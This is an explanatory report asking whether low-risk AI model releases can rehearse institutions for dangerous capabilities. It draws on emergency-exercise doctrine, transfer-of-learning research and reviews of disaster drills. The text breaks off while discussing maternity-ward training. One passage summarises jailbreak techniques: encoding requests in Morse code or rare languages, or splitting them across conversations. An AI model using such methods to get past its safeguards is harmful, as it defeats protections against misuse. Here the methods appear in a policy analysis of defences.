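# Can low-stakes AI releases rehearse institutions for dangerous AI capabilities?

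## What a rehearsal release is and who is supposed to learn from it

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a language model with weaker hacking abilities than its most powerful system, Claude Mythos Preview, which remained on limited release. Opus 4.7 came with new safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said that what it learned from their real-world use would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

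In this report, a rehearsal release is the release of a model of limited danger under precautions meant for more dangerous models, partly to practise those precautions. This kind of release has no settled name. Practice is only part of the purpose, because the model is also a product that people pay for. The company itself judges before release that the danger is limited, and it may be wrong.

A rehearsal release is like the exercises that hospitals, fire services and health ministries run to prepare for disasters that may never come. The question for AI is whether what people learn in a rehearsal transfers to a real and different situation. The answer depends a good deal on who is learning. An engineer who tunes a filter may learn a lot from a release even if the official who would one day have to act on a warning learns nothing from it.

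### Exercises and the exercise cycle

The World Health Organization (2017), in a manual for health ministries, treats an exercise as practice, training or evaluation in which people respond to a described or simulated emergency. The US counterpart is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) doctrine for organizations ranging from city governments to businesses. The US health department still refers hospitals to it in ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (2026), a reading list for emergency planners. FEMA divides exercises into those in which people only talk and those in which they act.

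| Kind of exercise | What participants do | What they deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to an explanation of plans and procedures | Nothing |
| Workshop | Write or revise a plan together | Nothing |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an invented scenario | Nothing |
| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in teams, and see the consequences | Nothing |
| Drill | Practise a single operation, such as one step of a response plan | One team and its equipment |
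| Functional exercise | Run the management of a response in real time against a simulated event | Command staff; other movements are usually simulated |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond as they would to the real event, typically alongside other agencies | People, vehicles and equipment |

A tabletop exercise is the only one of WHO's main exercise types that an organisation can hold without a response plan. Drills and functional exercises test an existing plan. FEMA recommends a series of exercises over several years, each more complex than the last and all serving the same priorities.

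An exercise of any size is supposed to follow a fixed cycle. Planners begin with an objective. FEMA suggests measuring performance against a capability target, which specifies a task, the size of the demand and a time limit. For example, a city might aim to contain hazardous material spills at a certain number of sites within a certain number of hours. The planners then write a scenario, an invented storyline. For larger exercises, they add a timed list of "injects", messages that controllers send to the players to make them act. If the players miss a step, a controller can send another message to give them a second chance. Evaluators watch, compare what happened with what the plans called for, and look for the root cause of any difference. The players hold a debriefing, which practitioners call a hotwash, immediately after the exercise.

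The evaluators use all this to write an after-action report, which describes what went well and badly and makes recommendations. The participating organisations then meet to turn the recommendations into corrective actions, each of which must have an owner and a deadline. In FEMA's model example, the organisations that respond to hazardous-material incidents in a fictional Central City are confused about their roles. The corrective action is a seminar to clarify who is responsible for what, with the planning finished in 90 days and the guest list in 105. Organisations should track each action until it is complete and then check that the change worked.

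The same standard can apply to AI. When a company releases a model to learn from it, the cycle begins before the release, when the company decides what it wants to find out, and ends only when something changes afterwards.

### Safeguards, classifiers, jailbreaks and staged release

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn a user's request into an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model independently.

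Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a released model. Some are built into the model, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests, and others operate outside it. The most important outside safeguard for rehearsal releases is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. One Anthropic safeguards plan lists real-time classifiers, more powerful classifiers that search past traffic for signs of trouble, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic also lets some customers use its models without the blocking after staff have checked their organisation and its security practices.

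The exemption exists because a request from a thief can look identical to one from a professional who tests a bank's defences. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the classifiers block activities with almost no honest use, such as writing ransomware, by default. Much security work is more ambiguous, and verified professionals can apply to do it with fewer interruptions. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers for its newer models. Somebody has to read the applications, so the safeguard depends on vetting as much as on software.

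A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users putting a forbidden request into Morse code or a language that is rare in the training data, or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces spread over separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones, and one project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers. Developers need examples of an attack before they can train a model against it, so their defenses usually lag behind new attacks. This is one reason to put a safeguard into public use before anything serious depends on it, though not a conclusive one, since a company can also pay people to attack it.

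Staged release means making a model available in steps and learning between them. The steps can go by size, as in 2019, when OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 before the largest. They can go by function, as when a developer lets customers query a model but holds back fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose). They can also go by group of users. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, gives the example of letting auditors and expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to expose its flaws) use a model before the public does. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar measure, in which registered users get access first and wider access follows if monitoring finds no problem.

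Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, counted gradual or staged access as one of six levels from a fully closed model to a fully open one, though it may be clearer to treat it as movement along that scale. In a staged release, the developer wants to learn whether this model is safe to give to more people, whereas in a rehearsal release it wants to learn whether its precautions would hold for a different and more dangerous model, perhaps one it has not yet built. A release can be both, but Opus 4.7 was a rehearsal with hardly any staging, because it went to all of Anthropic's products on its first day.

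### What a release can rehearse, and who has to be there

Procedures inside one company are the easiest to practise because the company can arrange them on its own authority. They include tuning the classifiers, vetting applicants for exemptions, investigating suspicious accounts and deciding when a problem is bad enough to withdraw the model. The people who would do these jobs in a real emergency must take part, including the executives who can halt sales. WHO similarly defines a participant as someone who performs the function they would perform in the real response. By that definition, a rehearsal run by a temporary launch team would train the wrong people if the team then moved on to other work.

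Coordination between companies and governments needs participants that no company can compel to take part. Each side has information the other lacks. Companies see how people misuse their models, and those that signed the EU code have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments hold classified intelligence about attackers, which companies generally cannot see. The two sides also need common terms. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks was designed to help companies and governments discuss the risk.

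A draft scale is a plan, though, and practising it requires the officials who would receive a warning to receive one and act on it. In emergency exercises, FEMA describes using a "simulation cell", a room of staff who send messages in the name of any agency that has not joined. A product launch has no equivalent, so if the relevant agency does not take part, nobody practises its role. And if the model is as harmless as the company expects, there may be no serious incident to report, in which case the reporting channel goes unused however well the release goes.

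Publication norms are shared expectations among researchers about when to withhold, delay or limit the release of a result or a model. Rival laboratories, university groups, journals, conferences and the websites that host models for download can each decide otherwise, so a rehearsal of these norms has to include them. A company that holds a model back sets an example, but whether it helps to build a norm depends on what others do when they have a comparable model and nobody can compel them to withhold it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best models with published weights, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If only the leading company holds back, it therefore delays public access to similar capabilities by months.

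The standard tools for careful release do not extend beyond the developer. Under structured access, for example, people can use a model only through an interface where the developer enforces rules, watches for abuse and can cut users off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to put regulators in charge of access, classes both structured access and staged release as decisions a developer makes about its own interface. A company can become very good at these decisions without changing how anyone else makes theirs.

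### How a release differs from an exercise

FEMA describes a well-designed exercise as a low-risk environment, and advises reminding tabletop players that nobody will blame them for their decisions. Actors play the casualties, whereas a release involves real users and real adversaries. If the classifier refuses a security tester's legitimate request, the tester loses working time, and if a criminal gets past the classifier, the criminal gets real help.

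A release is more realistic than even a full-scale exercise, because the attackers choose their own methods. But the company has a less clear view of events. Exercise evaluators know the scenario and can watch the players, while a company sees only the misuse that its monitoring catches, and some forms of misuse are hard to detect. A person with a working jailbreak also has little reason to report it unless the reward is worth more than the jailbreak. So if no misuse comes to light, the safeguards may have held, nobody may have tried very hard, or somebody may have succeeded unnoticed.

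Exercises also have an announced start and end, and FEMA tells planners to prepare a procedure for halting, postponing or cancelling them. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers has similar control, because it can adjust a classifier, send a fix to every user at once or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it, share it and remove its safeguards by further training. A company that publishes weights can still practise the decision to publish, but it gets only one attempt per model and cannot undo the release if it underestimated the danger.

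A rehearsal release is also funded differently from an exercise. An exercise is an expense, and FEMA's doctrine includes advice on budgeting for it. Opus 4.7 was on sale from the first day, at $5 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $25 per million output tokens, the same prices as its predecessor. A rehearsal that earns revenue can run for months and at a scale that no exercise budget would cover. But the launch will go ahead whether or not anyone has set an objective for it, and a company can describe an ordinary launch as practice without spending anything extra. Customers and competitors would also learn from a frank after-action report what had failed. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international assessment, lists companies' economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency.

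Finally, the players in an exercise know that they are in one. FEMA recommends separate briefings beforehand for senior leaders, controllers and evaluators, actors, players and observers. Anthropic stated its purpose when it announced Opus 4.7, but the model also reached customers through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and someone who uses it inside another firm's software may never have seen the announcement. This matters little for testing a classifier, because a request tests it whether or not the sender knows, but it does mean that people take part in a trial to which they have not knowingly agreed. It matters more for a government agency or a rival laboratory. An agency that does not know it has a part in the rehearsal will not hold a debriefing afterwards, and its staff will have no corrective actions to carry out.

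## The theoretical case for practising on weak systems, and the case against

A company that treats a fairly harmless model as dangerous delays its own product and annoys some of its users, and critics may call the precautions a publicity stunt. The argument that this is worth the trouble has four steps:

1. Models with dangerous capabilities will come.
2. The norms and procedures for handling them take time to form.
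3. People form them more easily while little is at stake.
4. The norms and procedures carry over from harmless models to dangerous ones.

All four have to hold. Someone can be certain that dangerous models are coming and still think rehearsal releases are a waste of effort, because the lessons might not carry over.

### The reasons to start early

The case for practising on weak systems depends largely on how soon dangerous ones arrive. After OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced part of the disagreement among AI researchers to their "beliefs about future needs". They reasoned that it may be worth developing publication norms that current systems do not yet need if much more harmful systems are likely soon, but that the effort is worth less if such systems are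 a long way off.

Nobody in 2019 could be sure which it was. Looking back on the decision five years later, Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and has since moved to Anthropic, compared the problem to financial trading, where a person may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train.

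An institution can also lose what it learned from early practice when the people involved leave. Clark left OpenAI, and so did Miles Brundage, who helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later headed policy research there. Their knowledge stayed in the field, some of it presumably at Anthropic, but OpenAI kept only what they had written down or taught to colleagues.

It has since become less doubtful that danger is coming, at least from hacking. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported that the company was making that assumption, and a few months later Anthropic kept Mythos on limited release. For other dangers, and for worse forms of hacking, the models of 2026 are still the weak systems on which people might practise.

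The claim that good procedures take a long time to develop draws on the history of other industries. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. The US nuclear regulator can quantify the risk of only those accidents that damage a reactor's core. There are no past incidents from which to estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, and there may be no firm answer until a model that can help already exists.

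Karnofsky wants companies to adopt imperfect practices early and revise them, as they already do with their products. Several have made if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain precautions if a model has a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind published such a framework in 2024 for risks it considered beyond the reach of then-current models, and hoped that using it would help the company prepare. Anthropic made its own policy more flexible after trying to follow it. Karnofsky suggests that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it settles the questions it left open. The record was thin by that test in December 2024, because companies had made few public revisions. Karnofsky discloses a marriage to Anthropic's president and, through it, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

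This approach suits companies better than governments, because a company can revise its policy whenever it likes, while every change to a law needs new political support. Karnofsky's options for governments include laws that require outside audits but leave the details to companies, and public institutes that can only advise. The approach also doesn't require a release. A company can revise a commitment after an internal test or a tabletop exercise, so Karnofsky's argument supports rehearsal releases only where they teach something that such tests and exercises cannot.

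### What low stakes make easier

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In an early statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI argued for deploying less powerful systems first, so that society would face fewer situations where it has only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would let people work out what they want from AI while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

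Low stakes also make it easier to cooperate. In 2019 a student tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 and planned to publish the copy. According to *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post that collects the correspondence, the student still disagreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning after an hour's talk with its staff. The student changed their mind because they accepted the argument that researchers need accepted safety norms before somebody builds something truly dangerous. Such norms would let a researcher delay a release to evaluate it without facing ridicule if the worry turned out to be wrong.

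But the copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published, and one commenter called the decision to withhold it purely symbolic. The student gave up little by cooperating, so the episode is weak evidence of what the same person, or a company with investors, would do with a model worth a lot of money.

*Pretrained AI Models* (2019) objected more broadly that scientists' moratoriums on their own work had been ineffective in several past cases. OpenAI's measures were weaker than a moratorium, and the paper argued that such limited self-regulation might even encourage people to pursue the technology. If so, early practice could make an industry look restrained when it is not. Releasing models without this practice also forms habits, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that if everyone gets used to releasing models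 the moment they are ready, each company's haste affects what the others decide.

A release can serve as practice even when the stakes are not trivial. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post from 2026, treats Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a first-step policy that could build transparency and track records for later decisions. Mythos was dangerous enough at the time for the restrictions to matter. A company that practises on such a model has more to lose from a mistake, but it finds out whether people keep to the restrictions when they have a reason not to.

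### Continuous and discontinuous progress

How much institutions can learn from a weak model depends partly on how close it is to the dangerous one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a discontinuous world, it wrote, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and it gave its caution over GPT-2 as an example. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next safe. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, in which developers release a system, watch how people use it, improve the safeguards and release the next.

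OpenAI's wording mattered to the argument that followed. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, apparently from an earlier version, OpenAI describes treating the systems of the day with caution "disproportionate" to their apparent power. In the version now on its website, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized" and says that safety lessons come from it.

Brundage disputed OpenAI's account of its history in posts reported by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment with GPT-2, by releasing it in increments and sharing lessons at each step, and that none of this caution had assumed a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage worried more that if OpenAI treated past caution as a mistake, its staff might come to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could delay a release.

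Brundage was defending work he had taken part in, but OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports him. As quoted in *The hacker learns to trust*, the company called its decision an experiment and said that the AI community would eventually have to deal with publication norms. It expected its concerns to grow over time, which does not imply that it expected a leap. Opus 4.7 does not fit OpenAI's division either, because Anthropic both applied precautions meant for a stronger model and planned to learn from ordinary use.

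Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment as helpful for now but disputes the assumption that progress will be smooth. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible examples of jumps that have already happened. He worries about phase changes, when old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He argues that a developer facing exponential growth will act too late if it waits for visible harm. He thinks iteration is valuable only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also thinks the caution over GPT-2 looks silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew that the full model would do no harm, and a staged release let OpenAI test this while it could still turn back.

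Two other critics disagree with OpenAI for seemingly opposite reasons. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, and doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Staged release*, doubts that staging helps much when each model is only slightly stronger than the last, because there is little increase in capability for staging to make more gradual. He wrote this before models showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and expected staging to matter more once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. He also thought staging would be unnecessary at a company that tested its models well and reliably caught misuse, but he knew of no company that did.

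Both arguments can be right. The larger the step in capability between two models, the more people need to prepare for it, but the less likely it is that lessons from the first model will apply to the second. This weakens the claim that practice is the only thing to do in a world where capabilities jump suddenly, because practice may fail even if there is no alternative. Rehearsal is most useful when the step is moderate, or when it is large but leaves some of the work unchanged. For example, a sudden gain in hacking ability could make a classifier useless, but the company would still need to know who may withdraw the model and how to reach them outside working hours.

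It also matters whether continuity refers to AI abilities or to their effects on society. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled that computers had suddenly passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and that daily life had gone on. Abilities can therefore jump without a similar jump in their effects. Effects can also jump after a small improvement in ability, if that improvement makes a particular attack succeed. A government agency would notice the effects first, so it could see little for years and then face an emergency, even if every technical measure rose smoothly.

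Some dangers may appear before there is any release to learn from. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-release testing suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, but is inadequate for managing the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests.

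The episode supports both sides. OpenAI learned from using a model, as the theory of iterative deployment predicts, but it did so without releasing the model to the public. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can responsibly go further in closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong. But the tests OpenAI had developed on earlier models failed to catch what the new one did. OpenAI had warned in March 2025 that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

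### What research on learning says about transfer

Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that the more features two tasks share, the more practice at one helps with the other. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains that their theory predicts transfer will occur often between closely related subjects, such as geometry and calculus (near transfer), and rarely between loosely related ones, such as chess and mathematics (far transfer).

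Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, found strong support for this in 14 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) with 21,968 participants. The programmes were meant to improve general mental abilities through activities such as memory exercises, video games and music lessons. Participants got better at tasks close to the ones they had practised, but their average gain on loosely related tasks was only 0.12 standard deviations. That gain fell to zero when the researchers compared trainees only with people who had done some other activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

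Companies can write a procedure down and give it to someone new, so they do not learn quite as people do. Research on corporate takeovers is a closer comparison. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) examined 449 acquisitions in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* and found that performance first fell with experience and then rose. Their explanation is that firms with a little experience apply it to takeovers it does not fit, while more experienced firms have learned to tell one kind from another. Finkelstein and Haleblian (2002) studied 96 organisations in *Understanding Acquisition Performance* and found that second acquisitions did worse than first ones, particularly when the two targets came from different industries.

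Ellis, Reus and colleagues (2011), in *Transfer effects in large acquisitions*, found that experience of large takeovers in the same line of business helped firms with later large ones, but that experience of small takeovers made the results of large ones worse. This is the result that should most worry anyone who practises on weak AI models. The harm was greater when the buyer and the target differed in their products and locations, but smaller when people perceived the two companies' cultures as different, perhaps because managers who see an obvious difference are less likely to rely on their usual routine. Firms choose their own takeovers, so some of these patterns may have other causes. Still, an AI company that has been through one or two uneventful rehearsals could be in the worst position, because it trusts its routine without having seen where it fails.

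Practice can even teach a response that kills people. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 hit turbulence from an airliner that had taken off just before it. The first officer worked the rudder pedals so hard that the tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground. The airline's course on recovering from upsets had encouraged pilots to use the rudder. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004), listed elements of that course and the design of the aircraft's rudder system among the contributing factors.

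The NTSB found that one simulator exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the effects of wake turbulence, and led him to develop ways of handling the controls that would have surprising results in a real aircraft. He also tended to overreact to wake turbulence, so the exercise explains at most part of his behaviour. An AI company could make a comparable mistake if it concluded from a rehearsal that its classifier can withstand attacks, when the weak model had attracted few serious attackers. Staff who investigate fifty alarms about a harmless model and find nothing may also learn to close later alarms quickly.

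A more realistic simulator may not solve this problem. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or simple computer displays, might be enough, with less danger of teaching something false. In medicine, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies comparing elaborate simulators with simple ones for skills such as surgery and resuscitation. Both kinds improved performance, and the average difference between them was only 1% to 2%. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* recommends that trainers worry less about whether a simulator looks like the real thing and more about whether it works like the real thing for the task being taught.

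A weak model can be good practice for a strong one if it requires people to do the same things. Checking whether an applicant works in security is much the same job whichever model the applicant wants to use. Setting the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request differs more between models, because a stronger model gives attackers more reason to persist and makes each missed attack more harmful.

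Practice may or may not reproduce the stress of an emergency. In *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, Low, Freeman and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 studies with 394 athletes and police officers. Those who had practised under simulated pressure outperformed control groups by 0.67 standard deviations in later tests under pressure. *Facing the fear*, a review of such training for musicians, describes two experiments by Oudejans and Pijpers with 17 expert basketball players and 17 expert darts players. Only those who had trained while anxious maintained their performance in a high-anxiety test. The tests were themselves artificial, and Low and colleagues call for measurements in real competition.

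The low stakes that make practice easier to begin also remove pressure that the real event will bring. This may matter little for an engineer who adjusts a classifier. But an executive who has only delayed products that nobody was waiting for has not practised halting one that brings in most of the company's revenue.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. The numbers that follow are invented.

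Net benefit = *qL*(*tr* − *d*) − *c*

- *q* is the chance that a real event happens.
- *L* is the loss it would cause.
- *t* is the chance that the practice transfers.
- *r* is the share of the loss that people then avoid.
- *d* is the share of the loss that lost credibility adds, because people who remember a harmless release take the next warning less seriously.
- *c* is the cost of the practice.

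Suppose a real event has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 200. The practice has a 30% chance of transferring and would then avoid 20% of the loss, an average saving of 6%. Lost credibility adds back 2%, leaving a saving of 4% of 200, or 8. After subtracting a cost of 5, the net benefit is 3. If lost credibility adds back 4% instead, the saving falls to 4 and the net benefit is −1.

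| Change to the example | *tr* | *d* | *qL*(*tr* − *d*) | *c* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.02 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Lost credibility doubles | 0.06 | 0.04 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The chance of transfer halves, perhaps after a jump in capabilities | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| The loss is ten times as large | 0.06 | 0.02 | 80 | 5 | +75 |
| The loss is ten times as large and lost credibility quadruples | 0.06 | 0.08 | −40 | 5 | −45 |

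The last two rows show that the severity of a catastrophe is not enough to justify practising. A larger loss makes the burden of practising unimportant, but it multiplies the harm from lost credibility as much as the benefit from transfer. For a large enough catastrophe, practice is worthwhile only if *tr* is greater than *d*, and both are hard to measure.

The formula leaves out the possibility that practice teaches the wrong response, as it may have done on flight 587. Suppose the original example also includes a 0.1 chance of this, and the wrong response would add 0.2 to the loss. That reduces the average saving by another 0.02 and changes the result from +3 to −1, the same effect as doubling the lost credibility.

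For the company, *c* may also be negative, because a rehearsal release is a product and its sales can bring in more than the precautions cost. If nothing transfers and lost credibility is 0.02, the practice does harm worth 4. A company that earns 5 from the release after paying for the precautions still gains 1, even if it bears all of that harm. If other people bear most of the harm, the company gains more and has little financial reason to find out whether anyone learned from the release.

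## Trials, comparisons and reviews of whether exercises improve performance

Exercises usually leave people more confident and better informed, and hospitals that run them often do better in later exercises. There is much less evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. The best evidence comes from maternity wards, where emergencies happen often enough for researchers to count them. One hospital reported far fewer injured babies after its staff began to practise, but a randomised trial in twelve other maternity units found no comparable improvement.

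Researchers often sort studies of training by the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: how participants reacted (including whether they felt more confident), what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, even within a simulation. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 19 teams of six clinicians treated a simulated case of eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. The teams that gave the right drug most efficiently had not scored higher than the others on tests of knowledge, manual skill or attitudes to safety.

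### What the reviews found

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that exercises improve participants' knowledge, competence and confidence, and help organisations find gaps in their plans. That evidence includes a 2017 scoping review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues. Scoping reviews map a field without necessarily judging the quality of each study. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports that only a few earlier studies had discussed the effect of exercises on a real major incident, and that these were mostly descriptive and weak in method. It also reports little evidence that healthcare staff retained their new skills or used them in daily work.

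Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, searched 30 years of research for simulations that tested how medical staff would respond to many injured people at once. They found 22 usable articles, none of which was a randomised trial. Thirteen reported changes that the organisers had made or planned to make, though some of these articles did not specify the changes. A planned change improves the response only if someone carries it out and it works.

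The review also found that exercises and real mass-casualty events produced similar lessons, which Ledbury and colleagues took as support for exercising. The similarity does suggest that the scenarios were realistic, but it could also arise if organisations kept finding the same faults and never fixed them. Skryabina and colleagues interpret lessons that recur across reports in this second way. Ledbury and colleagues concluded that the benefit of simulation in real incidents is "almost impossible to quantify".

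In *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on full-scale exercises, the most expensive kind. They screened 5,488 articles and found 20 relevant studies, all observational. Fifteen measured learning, by people or by the response system as a whole, and seven measured how participants felt about the exercise. Only one examined how staff behaved and what happened to casualties in a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. The studies' measures differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate. Pek and colleagues describe simulation as generally effective, but this mostly means that participants valued the exercise or met its standards on the day.

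Cheaper exercises have a similar record. In the Emergo Train System, staff respond in real time to an invented disaster by moving symbols for patients and equipment around whiteboards. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, compared exercises of this type with live ones and found that both helped staff understand their roles and find gaps in plans. Only six of the 36 studies covered the cheaper type, and the reviewers did not assess study quality. They compared findings from separate studies, which is weaker evidence than giving similar groups of staff different exercises and testing them all. They cite only one study for their conclusion that the learning carries over to real emergencies.

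Chambers and colleagues looked mainly for ways to design better exercises, but their review also suggests that the research is thin. Ten of their 15 studies evaluated a single exercise, often through a participant survey and its developers' reflections. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. The reviewers call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.

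The belief that exercises work is older than most of this research. In the introduction to another review, Carlström describes it as a widespread assumption and credits a 2004 article by Perry as the first to examine how exercises affect professional emergency staff. Perry found that the effects were rather limited.

These reviews draw on overlapping research, so they do not independently confirm one another. Chambers and colleagues, for example, took 86 of the studies they checked from the 2017 review. Organisers are also more likely to write up a large exercise that went well than a small one that taught participants nothing. Ledbury and colleagues consider this publication bias the greatest limitation of their own work. The reviews do show that participants commonly report learning something and that exercises expose faults in plans. An AI company that surveyed its staff after a rehearsal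 release would probably get similar answers, which would be equally weak evidence that the staff could handle a dangerous model.

### Comparisons between those who exercised and those who did not

Comparing groups gives better evidence than asking participants whether they were satisfied. In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) scored hospitals' performance in a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials and compared the scores with how often each hospital had exercised before. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the past three years scored significantly higher than the rest. Scores had no significant relation to a hospital's size, whether it taught medical students, how much preparedness training its staff had attended or how many years they had worked in the field.

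This is better evidence than a rise in confidence, because evaluators measured what the hospitals did. But the test was itself an exercise, and hospitals that often play tabletop exercises may become good at playing them. Learning researchers call improvement on similar tasks near transfer. It does not show whether the same hospitals would cope better with a real chemical spill.

Better hospitals may also exercise more. A hospital with a capable emergency planner, or a chief executive who cares about disasters, will probably sign up for more exercises and keep its plans up to date, so it could score well even if it had learned nothing from the exercises. Agboola and colleagues could rule out some simple explanations, such as size, but not unmeasured differences in commitment. A stronger study would randomly assign extra exercises to some hospitals and then test them all. Similarly, if the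 AI companies that rehearse most also handle emergencies best, they may have been more careful from the start.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 healthcare staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, nearly all of them to the Manchester Arena bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in an exercise earlier that year and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their training significantly higher, at an average of 3.61 against 3.06. The groups hardly differed on the other main measures. They rated their response about equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten in each group had been clear about their main role.

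Skryabina and colleagues nevertheless claim "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The survey cannot support so strong a claim, because staff rated themselves, starting more than two months after the bombing, and how the night went may have affected how they remembered their preparation. But the similar ratings do not show that the exercises were useless. Some respondents said that colleagues who had taken part in exercises guided those who had not. If so, both groups benefited, and comparing their ratings would not show the benefit. The survey was also small enough to miss a modest difference. Interviews with 21 of the responders gave more specific reasons to credit the exercises, but only for one city's plans on one night.

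### Emergency drills in maternity wards

Maternity wards offer a much harder test of whether exercises improve performance. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have minutes to free it, and pulling too hard can injure the nerves that serve the arm. An individual midwife may see few cases, but a large hospital has dozens a year, so researchers can measure how the babies fare.

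In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced a course called PROMPT, in which midwives, obstetricians, anaesthetists and other staff practise emergencies together. The one-day course included half an hour of practice on shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared births before and after the course began. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal outcomes* (2008), the share of babies injured at birth after shoulder dystocia fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Staff also freed the shoulder by delivering the baby's posterior arm more often, in 19.8% of cases, up from 7.4%.

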